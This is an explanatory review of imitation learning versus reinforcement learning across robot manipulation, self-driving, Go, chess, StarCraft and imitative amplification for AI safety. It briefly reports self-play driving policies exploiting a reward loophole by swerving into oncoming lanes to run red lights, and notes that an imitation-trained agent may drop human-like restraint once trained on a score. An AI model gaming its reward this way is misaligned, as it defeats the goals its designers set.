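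Robots remain far from general competence. On RoboDojo, a simulation leaderboard, the top model had an average success rate of about 36% in December 2026, ahead of entries from Nvidia and OpenAI, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). This shows that the present amount of data has not produced broad robot skill, whatever the training method, though a low score on a hard test doesn't establish that imitation is at fault.

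### Why walking robots rarely copy anyone

Engineers mostly use reinforcement learning in simulation to teach robots to walk and to turn objects in their fingers. Luo and colleagues cite a series of successes with this approach since 2019 and contrast them with the difficulty of learning from camera images on real robot arms.

Walking is well suited to simulation. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without breaking. A few lines of code can reward it for moving forward and staying upright, while scoring a folded shirt takes a human judge or a trained network. Legs and floors are also fairly rigid, but cloth and rubber belts bend in ways that are hard to simulate. Even simple objects can behave differently in a simulator. In the Toyota Research Institute's tests, robots were better at placing a kiwi fruit in the middle of a real table than a simulated one, and the team hadn't found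 out why.

Demonstrations of walking are hard to get because, although a person can guide two robot arms with two hands, no one can steer a dozen leg joints well enough to show a robot how to run. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker imitated its expert well over walks of any length they tried, so copying itself isn't the obstacle, but that expert was another neural network that someone had to train first.

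Turning an object in the fingers is similar. The operator can't feel the object start to slip, while a simulator can easily measure the object's orientation. RL hasn't made this skill reliable either. 机器之心's *CoRL 2026重磅开源！Sharpa世界联觉模型实现真实扰动鲁棒手内操作* (2026) notes that existing systems often rely on a fixed object, a fixed starting position or ideal sensors.

"Fine motor control" covers skills that need quite different training. Imitation is a natural starting point when a person can perform the task through the robot but a simulator can't reproduce it well, as with tying shoelaces. Reinforcement learning in simulation has the advantage when a simulator can reproduce the task well but a person can't perform it through the robot.

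### Competence, reliability and speed

Robots can become competent at delicate tasks through imitation. For tasks that people can demonstrate, imitation is also the efficient way to begin, because RL without human help never succeeded in Luo and colleagues' tests. This partly clarifies Hubinger's remark that one can't get motor control "out of language". Text is the wrong data to imitate, and using recordings of motor commands instead largely solves that problem.

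Reliability is much harder to reach. At 90% success, a robot that makes 200 coffees a day spoils 20 of them. Operators nearly always succeed at the tasks they demonstrate, so a robot that copied them perfectly would be reliable too, and nothing rules this out in principle. The obstacle is the amount of data needed to get close. The power law for new rooms suggests that each halving of the remaining errors requires recordings from nearly four times as many places, and on some tasks extra recordings didn't help.

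In theory, a simpler way to limit compounding errors is to disturb the robot during demonstrations so that the operator shows how to recover. But Zhao and colleagues point out that in fine manipulation, such disturbances can ruin the demonstration. A nudge that a running robot could absorb can knock a battery out of its slot. Corrections during practice avoid this problem, but the robots trained by imitation in Luo and colleagues' experiment received such corrections and still failed half the time. On present evidence, a developer who needs a robot to succeed 99 times in 100 should expect to train it with a reward.

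Robots that learn by imitation copy the pace of their demonstrations, which limits their speed. The diffusion policy that pushed the T-shaped block took 22.9 seconds on average, compared with 20.3 for its demonstrators. Teleoperation is slower than working by hand, and ALOHA's leader arms are heavy enough to stop operators from moving too fast. *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) reports that its operators also moved slowly on purpose to make the recordings more precise.

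Of the three goals, pure imitation helps least with speed. A developer can train on only the fastest recordings, as the shirt experiment did to remove mistakes, but that leaves fewer examples and can't produce a movement faster than any operator made. Corrections don't help much either. Physical Intelligence found that even experts who take over from a moving robot can't improve its overall speed.

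## Why has driving needed more than recordings of good drivers?

Driving suits imitation in some ways. A driver has only a few controls, mainly the steering wheel and the pedals, and any car fitted with sensors can record people driving. But good drivers very rarely make serious mistakes, and a copy has to be just as reliable because those mistakes can do great harm. American drivers travel about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to figures cited in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). At 40 kilometres an hour and ten decisions a second, that is one crash in about 750 million decisions. If a copy of these drivers made one mistake that caused a crash in every million decisions, it would crash about 750 times as often as they do.

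### A van that had to see its own mistakes

Pomerleau raised the problem of recovery as early as 1988 in *ALVINN*, which described a small neural network that steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. The network had learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each with the correct steering direction. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a human driver, but warned that they would need examples of getting back to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

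The later version, from Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned to follow a road from about five minutes of a person's driving. The person kept to the middle, so software turned each camera image into 14 extra views of the van in the wrong place by shifting it sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, up to 1.75 metres each way. The software then corrected the steering direction for each view. The training set also had to keep some older images, because the network could lose its ability to take bends while training on a long straight stretch.

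### Thirty million examples

Waymo, the self-driving car company, tried imitation with far more data. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) used about 30 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. It also made the task easier by giving the network a drawing of the scene from above, with other vehicles as boxes, and using a separate controller to follow the path the network produced.

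A driving model trained by plain imitation handled stop signs, red lights and lane-following in simulation. But in 20 tests with a car parked at the roadside, it hit the parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In another 20 tests, the model started off-centre before a bend and never recovered.

The team then altered some of the recorded paths, moving the car by up to half a metre and turning it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth route back. Trained with these artificial recoveries, the imitator handled the slower half of the bend tests but still hit the parked car about half the time. The team next added penalties for overlapping another object or leaving the road, but these didn't fix the parked-car problem while every example also rewarded copying the human. Collisions with the parked car fell to 10% only when the team switched off the imitation loss for a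 random half of the examples. That version drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

The bent paths are still demonstrations, although nobody drove them, but the penalties are a different kind of training signal because they mark certain outcomes as bad. The plain imitator drove worse than the final version, even though it predicted the human's path more accurately on 10,000 recordings of normal driving.

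### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator can also predict a driver's actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, and each image includes a dashboard light that shows whether the driver was braking in the previous image. In one minute, the driver brakes once, for three seconds, because of a pedestrian. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for only two of the 600 images, the one where braking starts and the one where it ends, so it is 99.7% accurate. A rule that looks for pedestrians but starts and stops braking half a second late is wrong for ten images, so it is 98.3% accurate. Training therefore favours the rule that uses the light.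 But when the learner drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so it never brakes, even for pedestrians, and the light never comes on. Covering the dashboard would remove information but make the learner drive better.

More recordings of the same kind don't fix this causal confusion, because the light matches the braking in all of them. The car's own past motion can mislead a learner in the same way. Bansal and colleagues point out that a network shown its recent path may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. To prevent this, they hid the past path in half the training examples. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, where an imitator that saw the car's past path predicted held-out human driving better than one that didn't. But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against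 3.4, with large variation in both counts. They add that Codevilla and colleagues later confirmed causal confusion in realistic driving. Removing memory can also hurt a learner, because memory can help it work out how an unfamiliar system responds, as in the tiller problem.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and the developer can't tell from the recordings which one the expert used. One way to find out is to ask the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, which is coached copying and needs far fewer questions than DAgger. The other is to let the policy act using different subsets and compare the rewards.

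Researchers haven't found a general fix for causal confusion that works from recordings alone. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes one form, the "inertia problem", in which a policy given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to the paper, each form has so far needed its own fix, unless the developer pays for an expert to coach the policy. It calls causal confusion a "standing hazard" of imitation learning.

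### Adding a reward for the hard cases

Waymo researchers later combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second clips. Their policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[\log \pi(a\mid s)\bigr].$$

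The first term is the expected reward from the policy's own driving in a simulator, discounted by $\gamma$ at each step. The second is ordinary behaviour cloning on the recordings $D$, weighted by $\lambda$. The reward $R$ only penalises coming within a metre of another object or of the road's edge, which is enough because the policy learns the rest of driving from the recordings. In situations unlike any recording, the second term gives little guidance, so the policy relies mainly on what it learned from the reward.

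A separate model estimated how likely each clip was to produce a collision or near miss. The table shows the share of clips in which each policy hit something or left the road after training on the hardest tenth of the data. "Closed-loop imitation" trains in the simulator to reproduce the human drivers' mix of situations and actions, with no reward for safety.

| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | General test set | Distance covered, relative to human |
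|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of clips, adding the reward cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitator. On the general test set, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined policy, though the difference is within the margin of error. The combined policy also covered less distance than the human drivers, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly.

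The absolute failure rates are hard to interpret because the other vehicles in the simulator replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. Failing in 2.81% of ten-second clips would mean a failure every six minutes. When the team examined 40 failures of each policy, a replayed vehicle had run into the policy's car in 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's. The test may therefore understate what the reward adds.

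Choosing the examples well helped plain imitation about as much. Behaviour cloning failed on 9.74% of the hardest clips when trained on all the data, but on 5.79% when trained on the hardest tenth. Training on only the hardest 1% raised failures to 7.66%, probably because too few examples were left. The combined policy was much less sensitive to that choice, with a failure rate of 3.61%. This supports Hubinger's hope that selecting informative examples makes imitation more efficient, but the approach is limited because the hardest cases are by nature few.

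### Half a million hours of human driving, or none

Waymo has since tested how much imitation improves with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on 447,000 hours of human driving. The models predict movements as tokens, much as a language model predicts text. As training computation grew, prediction error fell along a predictable curve, and so did failures when the models drove in simulation. Prediction error was a good guide to driving here, unlike in *ChauffeurNet*. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is because they changed only the scale, while earlier comparisons mixed different designs and training objectives.

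A car's sensors also record the traffic around it, which provides more demonstrations. The model learned about as much from ten miles of observing other road users as from two or three miles of recorded driving by its own vehicle.

This is the best evidence for imitation in driving, but it doesn't show that imitation eliminates crashes. The team counted a run as a failure if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human had, so a policy that was safer than the human because it waited longer could count as failing. The fitted curves also level off at a constant above zero. The researchers suspect this is due to limits in their data and inputs, but their experiments can't rule out that some errors would remain at any scale.

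Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, at Apple, used no human driving. In their *self-play* training, every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator ran the same policy, so the traffic became more skilled as the learner did. The reward covered reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying signals. Each simulated driver weighted these goals differently, so some drove cautiously and a few drove against the traffic. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight processors. It then beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which use recordings of real traffic.

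Self-play produces its own rare events. The team also discarded up to 80% of the experience, routine driving that would have taught the policy almost nothing. The trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but only in simulation, among copies of itself set to drive safely, so that figure can't be compared with the human crash rate. The simulator also gave the policy the positions of nearby vehicles, so the policy didn't have to recognise them in camera images.

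The result has been hard to repeat. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar but smaller policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with much less simulated driving. On one benchmark, these policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Apple's policy. Some cars ran red lights by swerving into the oncoming lane, which avoided the penalty because it applied only to the line across their own lane. The policies also mostly ignored stop signs when no one was coming, since the reward didn't cover them. Recordings of human drivers would have shown both rules without anyone having to write them down.

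### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving a self-play policy needs. They first trained a small imitator on recordings. Self-play then rewarded only reaching the destination without crashing or leaving the road, and added a penalty for acting unlike the imitator. In tests among replayed human traffic, they counted how often each policy caused a collision:

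| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% |
| Self-play with an imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

The human data probably helps by teaching conventions, such as who goes first through a narrow gap. Copies of one policy can settle on any convention that works among themselves, but a car on a public road has to follow the one people use. Half an hour of recordings is enough to show many of these habits, whereas an imitator trained on 52 days of recordings still had more than twice as many at-fault collisions. However, the combination left the road more often than self-play alone, in 1.4% of tests compared with 0.6%.

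Some developers now describe a similar mixture. PlusAI (2026), which makes self-driving software for trucks, states that its system trains on difficult encounters through self-play "anchored in real miles". The learned policy proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one. This description is the company's own and includes no failure rates. Waymo's papers describe research experiments, which may differ from what runs in its commercial cars. Researchers are also extending self-play to camera-based systems. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents a simulator that draws simple images fast enough for self-play, based on the view that a policy can learn robust driving from images that don't look real.

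### What an average leaves out

Imitation minimises an average over recorded situations. If a share $q$ of them are dangerous, the loss is

$$L = (1-q)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,L_{\text{dangerous}}.$$

Suppose one driving situation in 100,000 is dangerous, and the imitator's loss starts at 1 in both ordinary and dangerous situations. A change that makes the imitator 0.1% better at ordinary driving and 50 times worse in danger lowers the average loss to about 0.9995. Training to minimize the average would favor that change, and a developer watching the average would think the imitator had improved. A language model trains on the same kind of average, but one clumsy sentence in 100,000 rarely does much harm.

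With enough data and a large enough network, an imitator could in principle learn the dangerous cases too, but such cases are rare in recordings. Baniodeh and colleagues' recordings cover 5.6 million miles, and at the average American rate, people would have about 11 police-reported crashes in that distance. Recordings of those crashes would mostly show what not to do. The useful demonstrations are of drivers who got into trouble and then escaped it, and careful drivers produce few of these because they avoid the trouble.

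## Can an imitator become better than those it copies?

A self-driving car that drove exactly like a careful human would be a success. For other tasks, people want a machine that does better than any available demonstrator, which seems hard to achieve by imitation. Games are a good place to test this, because ratings put players of very different strength on one scale. On the Elo scale, the most common one, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four.

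### The better predictor played worse

In the board game Go, a player has about 250 legal moves each turn, so no computer can search every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion 5–0. Its training began with imitation. A network learned to predict the human player's next move from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time on games it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

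DeepMind then trained a second network by RL, starting from the imitator and rewarding only wins against its own earlier versions. This network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator. But the full AlphaGo program, which also searched through possible continuations, played better when it used the imitator rather than the second network to select moves to examine. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

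A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems. To test the value of human games, the team trained two networks of the same design, one to copy human moves and one through self-play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves and the self-taught one 49.0%. But when each network guided a search, the self-taught player, which had started from random moves, was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours.

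Prediction accuracy counts every move equally, though one or two moves can decide a game. An imitator can match a professional on all the routine moves and still miss the decisive ones. A player stronger than the professionals will also choose different moves when it finds better ones, which lowers its accuracy. Accuracy was a good indicator of playing strength among imitators, and small gains in it made AlphaGo much stronger, but it was a poor way to compare an imitator with a player trained to win.

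The human-trained network had learned from amateurs' games, so copying professionals might have worked better. But even a perfect copy of the best professionals would have lost to AlphaGo Zero. A version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, and AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11.

### How AlphaGo Zero copied its own search

AlphaGo Zero did use imitation, but the demonstrator was its own search. Its network takes in the board and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

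1. In each position, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out 1,600 short lines of moves on an imaginary board. The network's probabilities decide which moves the search tries first, and its estimates decide how good the resulting positions look.
2. The program counts how often the search chose each move and turns the counts into new probabilities $\pi_a$, which it uses to pick its move.
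3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's and its estimates towards the actual results.

The last step minimises

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The middle term is ordinary behaviour cloning with the search as the demonstrator. The first term brings in the reward, and the third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small.

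Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%. The search starts with A but soon finds strong replies for the opponent, so it uses 1,280 of its 1,600 lines to explore B. Training then pushes the network's probability for B from 30% towards 80%, B's share of those lines. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with B and can use the time it saves to look further ahead.

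After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On its own, the network was more than 2,000 points weaker than the search it had learned to imitate, but nearly as strong as the 2016 AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and searched using 176 graphics processors. Imitation had therefore given the network much of the benefit of search without the need to search during play.

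Each AlphaGo Zero network could surpass the one before because it copied a stronger player, the earlier network plus a search. Imitative amplification has the same structure, except that the model M copies a human who consults M. AlphaGo Zero has two advantages that imitative amplification lacks: the rules of Go let it work out exactly where a line of moves leads, and the result of every game corrects its estimates. A human comparing transit designs has no such result to learn from, so M can only become as accurate as the human's judgement allows.

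### Games where self-play needs a head start

DeepMind soon applied the same method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the resulting program, AlphaZero, lost none of its 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish. Starting from nothing works less well in StarCraft II, a video game in which players run an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. Players have about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step.

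DeepMind's StarCraft player, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested it against people online in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. With imitation alone, its average rating was 3,699. That was higher than 84% of players, but in the weaker part of the group it had copied. After 44 days of reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself, its rating was between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played. That put it above 99.8% of players.

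The gain from RL depended on the recordings. In a smaller experiment, the team rated several versions on a scale where a player that does nothing scores 0:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, also guided by strategies from human games | 1,540 |

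Vinyals and colleagues explain why trial and error works poorly here. A player that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it switches to aircraft, because building and using them well takes thousands of correct steps. Random experiments almost never complete all of those steps, so the player abandons aircraft before learning to win with them, whereas a recording shows the whole strategy working.

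An agent can also learn more from recordings than AlphaStar's imitator did. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) reports an agent that learned only from recorded data and won 90% of its games against AlphaStar's earlier behaviour-cloning agent. However, the paper's methods included offline RL, which uses the rewards in the recordings, so the gain may not come from better copying.

Most recordings of games are videos, which don't show what the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and Zhokhov (2022) trained a model to infer key presses and mouse movements from videos of the building game Minecraft, using a small amount of play in which these actions were recorded. They then used that model to label a huge collection of online videos and trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

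The Minecraft policy could already do some tasks before any further training. After more imitation and RL, it could craft diamond tools, which takes skilled people over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Baker and colleagues were the first to report a computer agent that could do this, and they say RL alone can't learn such tasks from scratch.

Self-play continues to produce players better than any human. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that ranked first in all ten weekly standings it entered. It won 189 of 256 games against the player the game's community considers the best ever.

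### Taking a vote among the demonstrators

An imitator can also surpass its demonstrators without a search or a reward, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show. They imagine $k$ experts who contribute equally to the recordings. A perfect imitator $\hat f$ chooses each move as often as the experts do on average, so its expected reward is also their average,

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

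It can't beat the best expert. But a developer can change how the trained model picks its moves by lowering the *temperature* $\tau$, which replaces the model's probabilities with

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as the experts did. As the temperature approaches zero, it gets closer to always picking the move they chose most often.

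Suppose one chess player always finds the right move in openings, another in middlegames and a third in endgames. Outside their speciality, each picks at random among five plausible moves, one of which is right. If the three kinds of position are equally common, each player finds the right move 47% of the time.

In an endgame position, the specialist plays the right move every time and the other two players each play it 20% of the time, so the right move makes up 47% of the recorded moves. The four wrong moves make up about 13% each. A plain copy therefore plays the right move 47% of the time, which is no better than any of the players does over a whole game. At a temperature of 0.5 the copy plays it 75% of the time, and at a temperature near zero it always does. The same happens in openings and middlegames, so the low-temperature copy plays perfectly although none of its demonstrators could.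 Lowering the temperature has the same effect as letting the three players vote.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small networks on human games from the chess site Lichess. The networks saw only the list of moves, not the board, and training used no rewards. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, and another only games by players rated up to 1,300. At a temperature near zero, both played at a rating of about 1,500.

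Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games by the network trained only on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder in different ways, so that a vote among them removes the blunders.

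### When the vote goes wrong

Sampling from an imitator at low temperature works like a majority vote among the players it copies, so it cancels their mistakes only if they make different ones. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, an imitator that chooses moves as often as the players do will fall for it 60% of the time, but a low-temperature one will fall for it almost every time.

A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not play better than they did. The researchers think its training data weren't diverse enough. In common positions, the stronger players' moves did vary less, and combining players' votes helps little when they already agree. The evidence for this explanation is limited because the researchers could measure variety only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The network may also have been close to the limit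 of its ability, since it had to keep track of the board from a list of moves.

Voting also can't produce a move that none of the demonstrators would consider. Zhang and colleagues say their results are evidence that a model can remove errors, not that it can reason in new ways. In imitative amplification, a low temperature could remove a human's careless slips from M's answers, but it would make M consistently repeat a misconception that most people share. M would also no longer copy the human exactly, since it would never give the human's rarer answers.

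### Copying a chess engine

If the people in the recordings aren't good enough, a developer can find a better demonstrator. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The 15 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates. The network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without searching ahead.

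The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, far above most of the players whose games supplied the positions. But it was weaker than Stockfish, the program it was trained to imitate. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2,299, while Stockfish, with the same thinking time as in the training data, was rated 2,711. With that difference, Stockfish should score about nine points in ten against the network. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't tell whether a bigger network would close the gap.

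The 2,895 rating probably overstates the network's strength. It was rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess, perhaps because people resign lost positions that a program would play out, or because programs exploit its occasional mistakes more. The team also let Stockfish choose the move when several all looked certain to win, because the network tended to switch between plans without finishing the game. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) adds that a claim of grandmaster strength would need tests in slow, classical games, which nobody has run with this kind of network.

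The choice of what to copy mattered too. Small networks trained to predict Stockfish's estimates for every move solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, while networks trained only to copy its best move solved 65.7%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so a demonstrator who scores all of them provides about 30 labels, while one who shows only the best move provides one.

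Chessformer, a more recent network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, learned from recordings of AlphaZero-style self-play by copying how often the search had chosen each move. Miłosz and colleagues identify two reasons why this is imperfect training for playing without a search. The move the search chose most often may not be the best one for a player who can't calculate what follows. A weaker player also gets into positions that the searching player would have avoided, which is the problem behind compounding error.

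After about 2,000 steps of self-play RL without search, Chessformer's score on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its success rate at finding a forced checkmate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Its overall playing strength was about the same or slightly higher. In 71% of the puzzles it had failed before RL, the right move was its second choice. After RL, it still failed every puzzle where it had originally given the solution a probability below about 5%. Yue and colleagues found much the same in mathematics, where RL mostly made a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

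AlphaStar gained thousands of rating points from RL, while Chessformer gained very few. This may be because AlphaStar had first imitated ordinary good players, whereas Chessformer had imitated a search that was already the product of a great deal of RL.

### Copying skill and copying learning

All these imitators copied how someone played at one moment. People also get better with practice, and in 2025 AI safety researchers argued online about whether imitation could copy that improvement too. One had proposed building safe AI by imitating humans. A critic objected that the copy would know what the person knew but couldn't work out new things over weeks and months, as the person could.

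The critic proposed a test in which AlphaZero trains through self-play until it reaches a rating of 2,500, with a version saved at every stage. An ordinary network then trains on the play of all these versions, from weakest to strongest. After that, its weights are frozen, and it has to continue the trend to 3,500 without any self-play. The critic was confident that it would fail. Copying the 2,500-rated player is fairly easy, but to continue the trend, the network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of further games, each followed by a search and a change to the weights, while its own weights stay fixed.

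The proposal's author replied that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human must learn too. On this view, today's imitators fall short because the methods are immature. The author thought a future imitator could pass the chess test if it could also play about as many practice games as AlphaZero. This is a large condition, because it restores much of what the critic's test excluded.

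Another participant sketched how a language model might do it. The model would write out a Go position with an estimated value for each point, then write out the positions that could follow and use them to correct its first estimates. Training the model on the corrected estimates would improve its play, much as in AlphaGo Zero. The critic didn't dispute that this could work, but said that some process other than copying a person would then be changing the model's weights. That matters for safety if the reason to trust the model is that it only imitates. For example, a Pac-Man player that learned to spare the ghosts by copying people will soon stop sparing them if it is then trained to score points.

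Results in games support the critic's view of existing methods. AlphaGo Zero's network learned a lot from its search, but the improvement from one round to the next came from running a new search and playing new games. None of these experiments tried to copy the learning process itself, so they don't rule out the author's hope. Language models pick up some tasks from a few examples in a prompt, which shows that imitation can produce learning over minutes, but we don't know whether it can produce learning over months.

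Imitative amplification depends less on the answer than the 2025 proposal does. M only has to copy what the human can do now with help, because the next round of training will update it. The difficulty returns when a question requires the human to spend months mastering a new subject. The human would have to break that study into written steps small enough for copies of M to carry out, and anything the human learned but couldn't write down would be lost.

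## Does it work to train a model to imitate an amplified version of itself?

Researchers have tested imitative amplification only on a small scale. AlphaGo Zero's network improved by copying its own search, but the program could also use the rules of Go to determine who had won each game. In imitative amplification, the only guidance is how someone splits a question into parts and combines the answers. A 2018 experiment tested whether this guidance is enough.

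### Learning puzzles from their parts

Christiano and colleagues trained a network from scratch on five kinds of puzzle. Each puzzle came with a set of facts and questions about them:

- A rule moves each of 64 items to a new place. Where is a given item after up to 63 moves?
- A list defines 64 variables, many of them in terms of earlier ones. What is the value of one variable?
- A table gives a number for each string of six binary digits. What do the numbers add up to for all strings that fit a pattern?
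- One-way links connect 64 points. How long is the shortest route between two of them?
- Links divide 64 points into separate groups, each with one labelled point. What is the label in a given point's group?

A hand-written program took the place of the human. To find where an item would be after 32 moves, the program queried the model M for the item's position after 16 moves, then for where an item starting from that position would be after another 16. When the program needed a basic fact, such as where one move takes an item, it looked that fact up.

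Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The program answered questions with M's help, and the software recorded its subquestions and final answers.
2. A second network learned to imitate the program, so that the program had to do less work.
3. The second network answered many more questions, also with M's help.
4. M learned to give those final answers directly, without subquestions.

M started with the easiest questions and moved on to harder ones, while the puzzles grew from size 8 to size 64. The difficulty increased whenever M could predict at least 85% of its teacher's answers, so even this schedule didn't depend on knowing the correct answers.

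M learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a network trained on the correct answers. That network needed tens of millions of answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the task, because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

The program always split questions sensibly and looked up correct facts, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment gives no evidence that people can split up real problems. It does show that a model can learn from its own amplified answers without a reward and without training collapsing.

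### How copying errors add up

In the experiment, M was always less accurate than its teacher. Such errors can grow from round to round, because each new teacher relies on several answers from M. Suppose M miscopies its teacher with probability at most $\delta$ on each question, the human asks $k$ subquestions, and one wrong reply is enough to spoil the answer. After $n$ rounds, the chance that M departs from a perfect tree of humans is at most

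$$\delta\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{n-1}) = \delta\,\frac{k^n - 1}{k - 1}.$$

The item-moving puzzle has two subquestions and five levels, so the multiplier is 31. If errors are independent and the copying error is 1%, M is right only 73% of the time at the top level ($0.99^{31}$). To be right 90% of the time, M would need a copying error of about 0.3%. With five subquestions instead of two, the multiplier would be 781.

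However, splitting the question well can correct errors. In the shortest-route puzzle, the program asks M for a first step, gets an alternative either from M or at random, and asks M which of the two is closer to the destination. Even a poor M can produce a slightly better answer this way, and M then learns from that answer.

Asking M the same question twice is a weaker check, because copies of one model tend to share its mistakes.

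### Summarising books with human helpers

OpenAI later tried a version with real people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The team split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised 10 to 13 of those summaries at a time, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

The human labellers worked on one step at a time. Above the lowest level, they read the model's summaries instead of the book, so a labeller who wrote a summary acted as an amplified model. Behaviour cloning on the labellers' summaries is close to one step of imitative amplification. The team also trained versions with RL, using labellers' choices between two of the model's summaries.

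Splitting the task saved a lot of labour. Reading a whole book took a labeller over 12 hours and writing the summary took another hour, while a single step of the split task took 10 to 15 minutes.

The team compared RL with imitation by training a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise single passages, giving each method the same number of labels. The two did about equally well with 10,000 labels each, but RL on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat imitation of 20,000 demonstrations.

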